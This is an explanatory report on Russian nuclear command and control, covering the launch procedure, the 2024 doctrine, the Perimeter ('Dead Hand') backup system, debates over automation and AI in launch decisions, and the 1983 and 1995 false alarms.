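# Russia and human control over nuclear use: Perimeter, Poseidon and the 2022 pledge

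## How Russia orders nuclear use, and where a human can be in control

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has a stockpile of about 4,400 nuclear warheads. Its strategic missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes. Orders to fire them pass through a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that detect an attack, support the decision about a response and carry launch orders to the forces. The Soviet Union developed the basic procedures from the late 1960s onwards, and Russia inherited them. Parts of the system have run automatically for decades. As armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in more of their work, other governments want the nuclear powers, including Russia, to promise that people will stay in charge.

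Under its ordinary procedure, Russia almost certainly could not use a nuclear weapon without a person deciding to do so at that moment. But Russian leaders can also give conditional permission in advance, and outsiders know much less about what would happen between that permission and a launch, so it is less clear whether someone would still have to decide at the time. The fullest open account, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), reconstructs the Soviet procedure largely from interviews and a book by the command-and-control specialist Valery Yarynich. This evidence is limited, and secrecy makes it hard to check.

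### From a sensor report to a launch

An alarm would start with satellites that look for the heat of rocket engines, or with the radars along the country's periphery. Software sorts what they detect into levels of threat, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a small role for the operator in this process. The level rises automatically, without waiting for the operator, who reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out and can argue that it is an error and should go no further.

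The warning then goes to the General Staff, the central command body of the armed forces. Podvig writes that officers of the early-warning force may have to confirm it first, though a "massive launch" alarm possibly goes straight through and they evaluate it afterwards. Once the alarm has been validated, a human duty officer at the General Staff has to call the leadership over a closed network named Kavkaz and set up a conference call. Specialists believe the call must include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

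Each of the three has a Cheget, a portable terminal that journalists call the nuclear briefcase. It connects to Kazbek, the automated command network of the strategic forces. If the three agree on a course of action, they use their terminals to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the launch equipment physically cannot carry out an order to fire. The preliminary command changes that, presumably by removing some locks, and opens the channels for a launch order. It doesn't launch anything, so the leaders need not be certain of an attack before they send it. A reader of Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), asked whether a Soviet leader could have skipped this step and simply ordered a launch, and was told that everybody had to go through the same motions.

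Then the General Staff waits for proof of an attack. In the Soviet procedure, this normally meant nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. The leadership would make its second decision, whether to order a launch, only after that proof. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have left a single missile, or even a single detonation, unanswered on the assumption that it was an accident.

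The launch order passes through the command posts to the crews, who are the last people in the chain. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, have almost 6,000 officers on duty. The crews' control over a launch may be weakening. Ryabikhin also describes a newer generation of the command network that can send combat orders directly to missile launchers, and leaves open whether a crew could still hold up such an order.

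### Who decides

*The Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (Russian government, 2014) states that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paragraph 20 of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024), also known in English as the Basic Principles, repeats this rule. Russia cited both documents in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where it also called human involvement in its nuclear affairs decisive, as the newsletter Strategic Simplicity noted in *Messages from Moscow* (2026). Neither version of the rule mentions computers or specifies when the president must decide, so permission given before an attack would arguably satisfy the wording as well as an order given during one.

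It is less clear how far the other two briefcases limit the president. Ryabikhin writes that the missile forces need codes from at least two of the three terminals, and Kristensen and colleagues also write that one of the other two officials must cosign. According to the magazine Russian Life (2025), both officials confirm the order. Korda, a co-author of the 2026 estimate, was more doubtful in *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?* (2020). Korda pointed out that no law or doctrine makes the minister or the chief of staff a nuclear decision-maker, so their terminals may only pass down the president's order. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

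The failed coup of August 1991 disrupted this arrangement. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated testimony that Russian prosecutors had collected. On 18 August the plotters cut communications at the Crimean residence of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, including those of the officers who kept his briefcase. The next day the General Staff ordered these officers back to Moscow with the terminal. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the division responsible for the president's link to the strategic forces, testified that nobody could operate the command system without that terminal. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the Soviet arms industry, said the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. *Strategic Command and Control*, an old page by the Federation of American Scientists, supports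 Maslyukov's account, stating that the General Staff has the launch codes and can start an attack with or without political permission.

The two witnesses may have been describing different routes: Boldyrev the ordinary one through the briefcases, and Maslyukov a military reserve route. Either way, they disagreed about which people can launch, and neither described a machine that could launch on its own.

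### What the 2024 conditions permit

The Basic Principles list five conditions that open the possibility of nuclear use. Two concern attacks with weapons of mass destruction and conventional aggression that critically threatens the state's sovereignty or territory. The other three bear on warning and command:

- reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies;
- reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and similar craft, once these cross the Russian border;
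- enemy action against critically important state or military infrastructure, if its loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

These conditions permit nuclear use but do not trigger it automatically. In 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Whether the damage was bad enough to disrupt retaliation is debatable, but somebody has to make that judgement, and the document leaves the decision to the president.

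The phrase "reliable data" allows for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors indicate incoming missiles but before any land. The purpose is to launch one's missiles before the enemy destroys them (Carnegie Moscow Center, 2015). Strategic missiles fly for only 15 to 30 minutes, so the leadership would have to decide in a few minutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls this the riskiest scenario, since a malfunction or a provocation could set off a catastrophe.

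It is uncertain whether Russia would fight this way. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project published notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. He distinguished between three kinds of strike that Western writers tend to blur. A *vstrechnyy udar* is launched before any enemy warhead has landed, an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* during the attack but only after the first explosions, and an *otvetnyy udar* after the country has absorbed the attack. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on the *vstrechnyy udar*, which is launch on warning proper. Geography was a large part of the reason. Without radars far forward of its borders, the Soviet Union could not count on having enough time to decide before the first warheads arrived, and satellites did not add enough.

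The Federation of American Scientists page contradicts this and calls launch on warning the principle behind the Soviet system. Khromov's testimony deserves more weight because he was closely involved in many of the decisions, but it covers only the Soviet period. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed data on a missile launch as a ground for nuclear use. Podvig suspects that Moscow may have added this to keep an attacker guessing, and that the old procedure still holds because the geography has not changed.

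The answer matters for human control because it affects what evidence the president has. A president decides in both cases, but must rely solely on the output of sensors and software when launching on warning. Waiting for explosions provides evidence that does not depend on the warning system.

### In the loop, on the loop and in advance

People who discuss military AI usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person decides it should, as when a missile stays in its silo until the president and the defence minister have sent their codes. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. A nuclear example would be a computer that began a countdown to launch when it detected an attack, with an officer who could cancel it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at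 a Glance* contrasts both with full automation, in which no person has a role. The operator in the Russian warning centre doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the alarm goes out without him and he can only argue against it.

Pre-delegation means giving launch authority in advance to someone lower in the chain of command, for use under stated conditions. For example, a president might tell officers in a distant bunker to fire if nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian soil and they can no longer reach Moscow. Podvig describes a similar arrangement, in which the preliminary command prepares the forces and authorises at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order itself, provided that it confirms nuclear explosions and establishes that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post have been lost. Perimeter, the backup system that Western writers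 call Dead Hand, is one of the channels that could carry such an order. Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post have.

"Automatic", "AI" and "delegated" mean different things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote beforehand, such as raising the threat level when a radar track meets certain criteria. An engineer can look up the rule and see why the level rose. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, a program adjusts its own settings until its outputs fit the examples developers give it. Nobody has written the rule, and often nobody can reconstruct it. Su and colleagues stress this opacity and a problem specific to the nuclear field, where there have been so few crises that developers have hardly any real cases to train on. Delegation gives authority to another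 human and needs no machine. An officer who holds the president's conditional permission can doubt a report, hesitate or refuse.

A promise of human control means something different for automation, AI and delegation. A simple device that launched missiles whenever a seismometer detected strong enough shaking would remove the human from the decision without using any AI. A machine-learning program might analyze satellite data while the president still makes the decision, which keeps him formally in the loop but relying on an answer that no one present can check. Delegation keeps a person in the loop even after the president is dead, but that person is not the one the doctrine names.

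Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, called replacing a human with AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical" in a December 2024 newspaper interview translated by Su and colleagues. He said that specialists had not yet fully studied even the AI his forces were introducing for routine operations, and that weapons of such power need constant human attention. The first reason depends on the current state of the technology, so it could cease to apply as the technology improves.

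### Why fear of decapitation favours automation

A decapitation strike aims to kill the leadership or cut its links before it can order retaliation, for example by destroying the Kremlin and the General Staff while the leaders are still on their conference call. The ordinary Russian chain is vulnerable to this because it depends on a few people, a working connection between them and a willingness to wait for explosions before retaliating, when the first explosion might be in Moscow.

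By Soviet estimates, enough missiles would survive an American attack to retaliate, if an order reached them. One document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

An enemy who believed that no order to retaliate would come might be tempted to strike. Specialists discuss this danger as a threat to strategic stability, a condition in which no side gains by striking first and crises do not push either side to do so. Two countries are in that condition if their missiles and command links would survive any attack, because neither could escape retaliation by firing first. The prospect of decapitation undermines stability because the attacker sees a chance of getting away with a first strike and the defender sees a reason to fire early.

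A government with this fear can launch on warning, but then it has only minutes to decide and must rely on its sensors. It can also delegate launch authority in advance, which means trusting officers it may no longer be able to reach. Automation looks attractive because it appears to avoid both problems. A machine needs no time to deliberate, it does not disobey, and engineers can put it far from Moscow. Su and colleagues expect new technology to make automation more tempting. If AI helps an adversary find mobile launchers and submarines, a state may doubt that its forces would survive, and the fear of falling behind may push it to automate more of its own nuclear forces. They cite a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to which China and Russia are increasingly worried about their mobile missiles being tracked. This argument is about incentives and is not evidence that Russia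 has decided to automate anything further.

The preliminary command was an older way of easing the same fear. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project explains that leaders who have sent it can wait for proof, because retaliation no longer depends on their survival. The reserve command post must then establish that the conditions have been met, a task that could fall to officers, a machine or a combination of the two.

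## Perimeter: the backup system for retaliation after the leadership is gone

The Soviet Union built Perimeter as a backup to Kazbek, the ordinary command network. It lets a small crew in a buried bunker order retaliation after nuclear explosions have cut off the leaders and the General Staff. The crew would launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders as they fly. Some people in the Soviet military called the system *Mertvaya Ruka*, or Dead Hand.

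The version of Perimeter that went on duty in 1985 probably could not launch anything until the people in the bunker acted. Soviet engineers had also designed a fully automatic version, but the military leadership apparently rejected it. The evidence for this account comes mainly from a few interviews in the 1990s and 2000s, in which men who had worked on Soviet nuclear command contradicted one another. Outsiders know far less about the system's present state.

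### Why the Soviet Union built it

Soviet planners doubted that they could retaliate after being attacked. Viktor Surikov, who had spent over thirty years building and testing missiles and their control systems, said in 1993 that the leaders who really understood the forces did not trust the communications, launchers or missiles to survive a first strike. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which a Pentagon contractor compiled from interviews with former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers.

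A country in that position is tempted to strike first. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) says that Soviet political leaders began in the late 1960s to insist on a real option to retaliate. The armed forces and the defence industry responded with stronger silos, better warning and, eventually, command rockets. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies largely on the American journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, says that work on Perimeter itself started in 1974.

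Soviet leaders would also have had little time to decide whether to launch. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, gave Hines and colleagues the Soviet figures for an attack by missiles launched from American soil. Satellites would detect the launch about 30 minutes before impact, but Soviet commanders did not consider an attack confirmed until radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, so the leaders could deliberate for more than ten minutes after confirmation and still launch in time.

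That margin disappears if the missile is launched from nearby. A submarine off the coast can hit targets inland within minutes. Early American submarine missiles were too inaccurate to be much use against anything but cities, but the Trident missiles that the US Navy introduced from 1979 were a growing threat to military targets. At the end of 1983, the United States began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Beudot puts their flight time to Moscow at six minutes. Vitaly Kataev, who had worked in the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, argued that the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, since most Soviet missiles were out of their reach. A missile that arrives in six minutes would hit before a procedure designed around 14 minutes of confirmed warning could finish.

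None of these weapons was in service in 1974, so they cannot be the original reason for the project, but they made it much more urgent as it neared completion. Kataev recalled that Central Committee staff regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

The leaders themselves were another weakness. Burr and Savranskaya recount a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, and then asked him to push a launch button. Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. He had a massive stroke in January 1976. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when the rocket forces were testing Perimeter, spent much of his time in hospital. With Perimeter switched on, such a leader could leave the decision to somebody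 else. The system's defenders say this would also make a hasty launch less likely.

Missile crews posed a different problem for the planners. Beudot, citing Hoffman's book, reports that many officers who received launch orders during exercises tried to phone headquarters to check them. Once, when the forces went on high alert by accident, all but one officer either did nothing or called to ask whether the order was genuine. This hesitation is a safeguard in peacetime, but after a decapitation strike it could prevent retaliation, because nobody would answer the phone. Soviet engineers had already begun reducing the crews' role in the mid-1970s with Signal-M, a version of the ordinary command network that included a remote launch button. Perimeter went further and bypassed the silo crews altogether.

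### The test of 13 November 1984

Western readers learned how the system worked largely from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), a newspaper article by Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist at the Brookings Institution. The article begins with a test that American intelligence had watched without recognising its purpose.

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Blair later concluded that the first missile had launched the second. He based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the command system, and US officials corroborated key details of their accounts.

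The exercise began in a simulated war room in Leningrad, where the General Staff sent an activation message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station transmitted a launch order to the Kapustin Yar test range, where an SS-20 medium-range missile had been converted into a command rocket. The rocket flew within radio range of the silos in Kazakhstan that held SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet intercontinental missiles, and relayed the order. One SS-18 then launched and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

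The test is good evidence that the radio relay worked, but much weaker evidence of how the trigger worked. The General Staff started the sequence, there was no nuclear explosion for sensors to detect, and Blair's account does not cover who or what at the radio station released the order to the SS-20. American sensors could not have distinguished a fully automatic station from one with an officer at a switch.

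Knowledge of the system spread slowly among American officials even after 1993. James Woolsey was director of the CIA when Blair's article appeared, but he was evidently surprised when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the system to him years later. He replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009).

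### From the switch to the launch

Valery Yarynich gave the most detailed account of Perimeter. Podvig also drew on his book for the ordinary launch procedure. Yarynich was a colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces when his superiors assigned him to perfect the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) calls troubled and "partially automatic". He described it at length to Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The sequence below combines his description with Blair's article and other accounts.

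1. Activation (human). A high official switches the system on in a crisis. According to Blair, the General Staff does this by sending the bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles, after which the bunker can operate on its own. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that they could not trigger the system by accident because it is normally off.

2. Search for nuclear explosions (machine). Sensors measure ground shocks, radiation and air pressure, and some accounts add flashes of light. Using several kinds of sensor should reduce false alarms, since an earthquake shakes the ground but gives off no burst of radiation.

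3. Check for a living command (machine, possibly with human confirmation). If the sensors indicate an explosion, the equipment tests whether any link to the General Staff still works. If one does, and a set time passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because officials who can give the order themselves are presumably alive. Thompson put this period at probably between 15 minutes and an hour.

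4. Transfer of authority (from machine to human). If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the crew in the bunker, and the rest of the military hierarchy no longer has a say.

5. Launch of the command rockets (human in most accounts, machine in some). The crew decides whether to fire them. Witnesses disagree most about this step.

6. Broadcast (machine). The rockets rise over the missile fields and transmit the launch order together with the authorising codes. Blair writes that they fly for about 30 minutes. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from Podvig's reference book on the Russian arsenal, gives a range of 20 to 50 minutes.

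7. Launch of the nuclear missiles (machine for the silos, uncertain for other forces). Missiles in silos can fire without any action by the crews of their regiments. Blair writes that mobile missiles on trucks would fire automatically as well. The chapter makes that claim only for silos, and adds that submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too. A bomber would still need a crew to carry out the order.

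The engineers worked hard to make step 6 survive a nuclear attack. According to Korobushin, the command rockets' silos could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre of pressure, compared with just over 100 for ordinary Soviet missile silos. Blair describes a buried low-frequency antenna that carries the order from the bunker to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.

Hoffman described steps 2 to 4 a little differently, in remarks that Daily Kos (2009) reproduced. In his version, three or four duty officers sit in a concrete globe deep underground and work through a checklist themselves: whether the switch is on, whether all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders has stopped, and whether there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If every answer is yes, they have the power to launch. So it is not certain whether a machine gives the officers the power to launch or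 whether they read the instruments and reach the conclusion themselves. In both versions they depend on the same sensors, since they would have few other ways to find out what had happened from inside a sealed bunker without communications.

Yarynich thought this crew was an important safeguard. Beudot reports that he called the officers a "last layer of sanity" and doubted that they would see any point in retaliating once half the world was gone. Hoffman, however, expected a well-drilled crew to follow the checklist. When Thompson raised the same objection with Yarynich and asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

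I think this exchange is about training and temperament, which a diagram of the system can't settle. But the design does change who exercises human judgement. In the ordinary procedure, the order reaches many crews, and some of them may well hesitate. Perimeter leaves the last decision about a full-scale retaliation to a handful of people who have been instructed to expect exactly the conditions in which they would be acting.

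### Who or what fires the command rockets

The main accounts of step 5 are hard to reconcile. Blair himself gave two of them. In 1993 he wrote that warheads could be "launched automatically", but by 2007, when Ron Rosenbaum quoted him in Slate, he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

| Source | Connection with the system | What launches the command rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | Sensors, once someone has switched the system on |
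| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | Not sensors: the military dropped the automatic trigger |
| Kataev, 1993 | Adviser in the Central Committee's defence department | Sensors, after manual activation |
| Surikov, 1993 | Designed the automatic trigger | Not sensors: the military rejected his design |
| Blair, 1993 | Interviewed designers and operators | An automatic apparatus, with a small team present |
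| Yarynich, 2009 | Helped to build the system | The bunker crew |
| Hoffman, 2009 | Journalist | The bunker crew |

Surikov's testimony is the most useful on the fully automatic version, because he worked on it himself. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed a system in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary responsible for military industry, approved the concept. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". He had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and he named the people involved.

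Korobushin was the general who advised against it, yet nine months earlier he had told the same research team that Russia had a working system that would launch all its remaining missiles automatically, without anyone pushing a button. He may have exaggerated, because he was answering a question about an American directive on nuclear war plans and wanted to show that such plans were futile. He may also have been describing the design rather than what the forces deployed. But he had been in charge of this kind of equipment, and neither explanation is strong enough to dismiss his account.

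Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "automatic". Some witnesses call a system automatic if it fires by itself once someone has switched it on, and others do not. Kataev said that Perimeter was not completely automatic, but apparently meant only that a person had to activate it. Everyone agrees that the last steps are automatic, since the command rockets can fire silo missiles without their crews. An officer thinking of those steps could truthfully say that nobody needed to push a button at the silo.

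Blair's 1993 article contains a similar ambiguity. He wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was totally automated. If those procedures included releasing the launch order, his team and Yarynich's crew could be the same people. It would still be unclear whether they had permission to refuse, but they could refuse even without it, because the order could not go out unless they acted.

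There was at least one more automatic design. The chapter in Podvig's book describes a plan in which the command post, once activated by a leader, would launch the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a certain period. This would have put a human on the loop. The military rejected the plan because the countdown might have been impossible to stop. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* concludes that "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in this form, and that the rockets need a human order from the central command post or a reserve one.

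Danilevich gave much the same reason for abandoning automatic triggers. According to Burr and Savranskaya, he said the military had explored them, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and halted their development. He advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, so he was well placed to know about such a decision, although he did not build the equipment.

On balance, a crew probably has the final say. Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich knew the project from different positions, and all three rule out a launch by sensors alone. The agreement among later writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Thompson relied heavily on Yarynich and many of the articles that followed relied on him second-hand. The chapter in Podvig's book cites Yarynich and Blair among its few sources and warns that there is almost no information about the Russian command system. Burr and Savranskaya caution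 that interviews suffer from selective memory and the passage of time. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov conversations are summaries from notes, so the two men's exact words are uncertain.

Hines inferred that Akhromeyev was chief of the General Staff when he rejected the automatic trigger. Akhromeyev took up that post on 6 September 1984, less than ten weeks before the November test. If Hines was right, the leadership gave up the trigger only when the rest of the system was almost ready, and might have seriously considered deploying it until then.

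### When it went on duty

The best-supported date for Perimeter's entry into service is 1985, though sources range from the early 1980s to 1986. West Hawaii Today and Beudot both give 1985, and some accounts specify January. That date also fits the November 1984 test, which looks like one of the last rehearsals beforehand.

The 1983 date comes from *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion piece in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen. The chronology is inconsistent because, according to the piece, the system went on duty in 1983 but was still flawed and unfinished when Yarynich took it over in 1984. Kataev recalled that Perimeter was operational by the early 1980s, but he was speaking about a decade later and may have been thinking of the command rocket's flight tests, which began in 1979.

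According to the Russian defence ministry's website, as cited by Ryabikhin, the rocket forces introduced Perimeter in 1986. That date may refer to a later stage, since the first equipment was already on duty before flight tests ended in 1986.

### The American command rockets

The United States also had command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which could broadcast orders to the nuclear forces if an attack had destroyed the normal links. It built seismic and radiation sensors too, and used them to monitor nuclear tests and explosions around the world. But according to Thompson, fear of accidents kept the United States from connecting the sensors to the rockets as part of a system for retaliating after the leadership's death.

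If the Soviet military did reject the automatic trigger, the two systems were more alike than this contrast suggests, because people launched the rockets in both. Perimeter would then be distinctive because sensors and a link check helped determine when its crew received authority to launch.

The United States dealt with the same danger by delegating launch authority. Blair compared Perimeter with the authority that US commanders held to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are almost identical to those on the Soviet checklist, but American officers had to judge for themselves whether the conditions had been met. Blair described the American version as having "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The American arrangements existed from the 1950s until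 at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect.

Giving more commanders launch authority means more people can stop to think, but also that more can make a mistake. The Soviet leadership had traditionally kept nuclear authority very centralised, and Perimeter let it prepare for its own death without giving standing authority to officers across the country.

### What is public about its present state

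The Russian government has said very little publicly about Perimeter. The defence ministry's website describes it as an automated complex for managing a massive retaliatory strike. In 2011 Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin, who has held research posts at the Russian Diplomatic Academy, writes that its characteristics and capabilities are unknown, and that most of what is said about it comes from rumours in the Western media.

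"On combat duty" means that crews maintain the system and could use it. It does not necessarily mean that someone has activated it. Beudot writes that Perimeter constantly collects and analyses data, which conflicts with Korobushin's statement that it stays off until a crisis. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place but "on lower alert".

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise Perimeter. The chapter in Podvig's book mentions a newer version, Perimeter-RTs, whose command rockets are modified SS-25 mobile intercontinental missiles. These would be harder to find than rockets in fixed silos. Yarynich knew the 1985 system very well, but by 2009 he no longer had inside knowledge of its equipment. He told Thompson that engineers were continuously upgrading Perimeter, so he was no longer sure whether the crew had a button, a key or some other switch.

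Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of the rocket forces' main staff, has questioned whether the upgrades are enough. In 2018 he said that Perimeter might become ineffective if the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had eliminated the Pershing II and similar missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019. Yesin was knowledgeable, but his comment was not an official assessment.

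There is even less evidence for reports that AI runs Perimeter. Ryabikhin repeats a claim that the central component uses AI software but calls it unconfirmed. The procedure Yarynich described does not need AI. It is rule-based automation that follows a short series of fixed conditions, and engineers could build it with early 1980s technology.

Readers may overestimate how much is known about Perimeter because there are so many articles about it. ABC News and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, both summarised Thompson's September 2009 article within weeks of its publication. The center wrote that authority would pass to a single man in a bunker, whereas Hoffman described three or four officers there. Such differences usually come from retelling, not new evidence. Hoffman placed the bunker in a small town outside Moscow and Beudot placed it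 under the Ural Mountains, though there may be more than one.

In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mentioned the system by its nickname, the "Dead Hand", in a social media post during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. Medvedev holds none of the three nuclear briefcases, and his taunt gave no information about how Perimeter works or whether anyone had switched it on. Still, the episode shows that just mentioning the system can prompt a military response.

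No public evidence establishes whether the bunker crew is still there. Karakaev's 2011 confirmation did not cover the crew, and Yarynich's account describes an arrangement that is now four decades old. Karakaev's 2024 objection to AI in the launch decision is some evidence that a crew remains, but it does not rule out an automatic trigger. Surikov's design used sensors and fixed rules, and a modern version could do the same without AI.

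## Russian missile warning: false alarms and the arrival of AI

Perimeter's crew would act only after nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership. Officers in the missile-warning centres have to decide much earlier, before anything has exploded, whether an attack reported by a computer is real. If they pass on a false report, the president still makes the formal decision, but bases it on that error. The best-known Russian examples of this risk are a satellite alarm in September 1983 and the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous either incident was.

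### The satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet ground radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, and the Soviet Union hoped the satellites would double that.

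A siren went off and the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then more launches, until the count reached five. Chatham House, a London research institute that reconstructed the night mainly from Petrov's interviews, writes that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and estimates that there were eight to 15 minutes for checks. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes an interview with the news agency TASS in which Petrov said he rang his superiors after two minutes to say the alarm was false.

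Petrov expected an American attack to be massive, so five missiles from a single base made no sense to him as a first strike. Neither radars nor telescopes confirmed the launches. He also distrusted the warning's reliability rating, which he thought was too high to be technically possible under the conditions. Petrov was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Blair, who occasionally met him, believed that his training had not conditioned him into "accepting computers' assessments as final". Still, Petrov was far from certain, and later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

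The likely cause was sunlight. Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that a rocket's hot plume would stand out against the blackness of space. That night the sun, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the satellite Cosmos 1382 lined up. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and that the computer counted another launch each time a different cloud did so. This explanation depends on the position of one satellite, so it is hard to reconcile with Chatham House's statement that other satellites in the network gave matching readings. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, because a reflection that reaches one satellite will miss another at a very different angle.

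Podvig argues in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that Petrov did not prevent a nuclear war. By his account, the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command centres above Serpukhov-15 would have assessed it: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Even if all of them had believed it, the most drastic result would have been the preliminary command that readies the forces, and the Soviet Union would still have waited for nuclear explosions before launching anything.

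Podvig is also certain that somebody higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, which is harder to accept than the rest of his argument. Senior officers could compare the satellite data with radar data, but radars would not have seen real missiles until about half the warning time had gone, so empty radar screens proved little at first. Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's account that the General Staff was calling him for more information. If all three levels of review relied on the same bunker for information, they added less protection than they seemed to. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack.

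The article from PIR Center, a Russian think tank, is more dismissive. It relies on Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who said that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control loop. According to the article, Petrov's duty was to report the signal and his superiors' was to analyse it. The article also notes that Petrov's story changed between interviews, for example on whether he used information from the soldiers who watched the monitors, which is a reason for caution about the details. But if the rules did require him only to pass the signal on, his decision to call it false looks more important, because it was a judgement he was not required to make. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account, and adds that the system's designers were particularly proud that computers made the assessment instead of people.

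### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Operators at the Olenegorsk radar station in the Russian Arctic saw what looked like a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket was larger than Norway's earlier ones and flew higher, partly because it used the first stage of a retired American tactical missile.

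This time the sensors correctly detected a large rocket, but the operators misread it because they had not seen Norway's notice of the launch. Chatham House recounts that the Norwegian foreign ministry had written to Russia and other neighbours on 21 December 1994 to announce a launch between 15 January and 10 February. The letter gave the launch site and the areas where the rocket would come down. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that it never reached the warning crews, for unknown reasons. Others blame the Russian foreign ministry or the postal service.

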